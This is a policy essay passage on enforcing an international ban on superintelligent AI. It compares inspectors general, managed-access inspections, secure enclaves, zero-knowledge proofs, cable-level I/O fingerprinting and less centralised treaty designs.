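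An inspector general works inside an organisation and can read secret files that judges and journalists never see. But the people under investigation may be able to dismiss the inspector. President Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An AI agency's inspector general would be safer if the countries without a council seat appointed them, since those countries would have the most to fear from the agency and no part in running it.

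Separating the people who look for violations from those who use force makes it harder to invent evidence for an attack. Publishing the evidence also makes this harder, because outside experts can check it. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Like UNMOVIC, the agency didn't work for the governments that wanted a war. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. An independent inspectorate can make an unjustified attack more embarrassing, but voters, allies or parliaments would have to prevent it. Publishing the evidence might also expose an informant or help someone else build the forbidden system.

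Requiring several rival states to agree to an attack would do more to restrain the attacker, provided those states physically controlled the means of carrying it out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals under which a large training run could start only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. Chip designers could apply the same idea to remote shutdown orders, so that no government alone could disable another country's data centres. The rivals might still deadlock or trade favours, as they could on MIRI's council. Giving a third signing key to a group of smaller countries would make trading favours harder but add another veto.

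Expiry dates force the enforcers to justify their powers again. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but it made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, a broad power to demand business records, lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. Expiry works only if a legislature or council is willing to let a power lapse. The safest approach would be to set expiry dates for the powers of search and attack but not for the ban itself, because a known end date for the ban would encourage developers to prepare for a race.

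A right to withdraw protects members from a treaty that becomes oppressive, especially if many of them could leave together. But a country planning to build ASI could use the same right, much as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI draft guards against this by requiring a departing country to give up its large clusters, but this also weakens the threat to leave. Scher and colleagues mention another option, housing important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. That would give some smaller countries leverage over the large ones.

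The enforcers would probably use AI systems too, and these wouldn't refuse an illegal order unless they were designed to. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal proposal, suggests that states build AI agents that obey their governments except when an instruction would break a designated treaty. An agent that monitored data centres could then refuse to search for a president's critics. But other governments would have to inspect the agent to verify that it had no hidden loyalty and that nobody had replaced it.

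### Inspection that reveals less

If inspectors learn fewer secrets, they can do less harm with what they know, and companies and armies have less reason to keep inspectors out. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors learn through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether relevant substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't hiding a violation. Inspectors can also run their instruments in a "blinded" mode, which displays only the chemicals relevant to the Convention.

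Britain rehearsed these methods at its own military sites while governments were negotiating the Convention. Challenge inspections have never been used, so nobody knows how well they would work against a determined cheat.

They would also work less well in a data centre. A nerve agent is a particular molecule, whereas legal and illegal AI work can use the same chips and much the same arithmetic. A host that logged off the computers would be hiding the evidence. Measuring electricity use from outside doesn't solve this, since Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only weak limits on hidden computation.

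The alternative is to let a computer examine the secrets and report only the answer. A secure enclave is a protected environment on a chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into the chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the software it is running. Outsiders can check the signature and the hash before they send any data.

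In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test a secret model with secret questions. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the industry group MLCommons supplied private safety questions. Both went into an enclave on an H100 in Google's cloud. Each side had to approve the other's code but could hide parts of its own if those parts used only functions that couldn't send data out. The evaluators received the overall scores without seeing the model's weights, and Google never saw the questions. A trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2, a small and outdated model, with five rows of test data.

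The protection would fail if the cloud company and the chip maker conspired. Google owned both the model and the cloud in this test, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers. China could hardly accept that arrangement, because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American. Somebody also has to protect the machines from physical attack, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations of this technology and systems ready for regular use.

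The Google test showed how a finished model behaved, but inspectors enforcing a compute limit need to know how the developer trained it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the developer records hashes of the model during training. A checker later loads a saved stage of the model into an enclave, repeats some of the training steps and compares the results. This can show that the recorded work took place as described, but not that the developer recorded everything.

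A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so it needs no trusted chip. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a developer first commits to a model by sending the auditor a kind of sealed copy. The auditor chooses the test data only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then proves how the committed model scored. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove, and the auditor could check them in under half a second.

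The developer could still commit to a weak model and hide a stronger one. Proving the whole training process would be more useful but is far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network much smaller than today's leading models. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables instead of the chips. A device would record a hash of all the data entering or leaving a data centre, and inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later choose some at random and make the operator send the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and check the results. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand,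 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

People would still have to visit the site to check that no hidden cable or radio bypassed the device and that nobody was carrying out hard drives. The cable monitor would make it difficult to get a secretly trained model out, but it wouldn't directly stop the training run. None of these methods can find a cluster that its owner never declared.

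### Designs with less power at the centre

Governments could also avoid creating such a powerful central body. The table compares the MIRI coalition with four less centralised designs.

| Design | Who could stop a secret private project | Who could stop a superpower's own project | Who could abuse the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI coalition | The United States and China, almost anywhere | The other superpower, by agreement or force | The United States and China, against everyone else |
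| National prosecution under a treaty | The country where the project is | Nobody outside that country | Each government, against people within its reach |
| Chip export controls | The countries that supply chips and chip-making machines | Suppliers could slow China, but hardly the United States | The supplier countries, against every buyer |
| Inspection of rivals by each other | Each rival, on its own territory | Nobody directly, though the other rival could expose it | Each rival, at the risk of retaliation |
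| Limits built into chips | The chip itself, if nobody has tampered with it | The chip, unless the superpower makes its own | Whoever can change the limit |

Leaving prosecution to national governments would weaken enforcement the most. No foreign inspector would enter a data centre, and a company with a grievance could go to its own country's courts, but a government that wanted ASI would not prosecute its own scientists. Aguirre also proposes building limits on computation into chips. These limits would apply to government laboratories as well as start-ups and would reduce the need for inspectors to read anyone's code, but a country with its own chip industry could leave them out.

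Chip controls could let governments do without many of the most intrusive searches, provided that algorithms improved slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking and transfer controls to remain effective for longer than searches for hidden clusters as the computation needed for a dangerous system falls. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to find the hidden ones only once, at the start. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would gradually lose its value. But the United States and a few other suppliers could still cut off a country for reasons unrelated to ASI, and that country would need somewhere to appeal.

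If the United States and China inspected only each other, most countries would keep control of their own data centres. Each inspector would also have a reason to behave, as under the missile treaty of 1987. But developers elsewhere could carry on, and MIRI expects the closest to catch up in a couple of years. Chip controls could lengthen that period considerably, because developers in other countries would struggle to get enough hardware.

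The most promising compromise is probably to combine the three: the United States and China would inspect each other, suppliers would track new chips, and national courts would try individuals. An ombudsperson could hear appeals from anyone who lost access to chips. Nobody would have special permission to bomb a data centre in a third country, so a government there with enough hidden chips could keep developing dangerous AI unless the Security Council acted. Few governments could do that while advanced chips remain scarce, but more could as algorithms improved.
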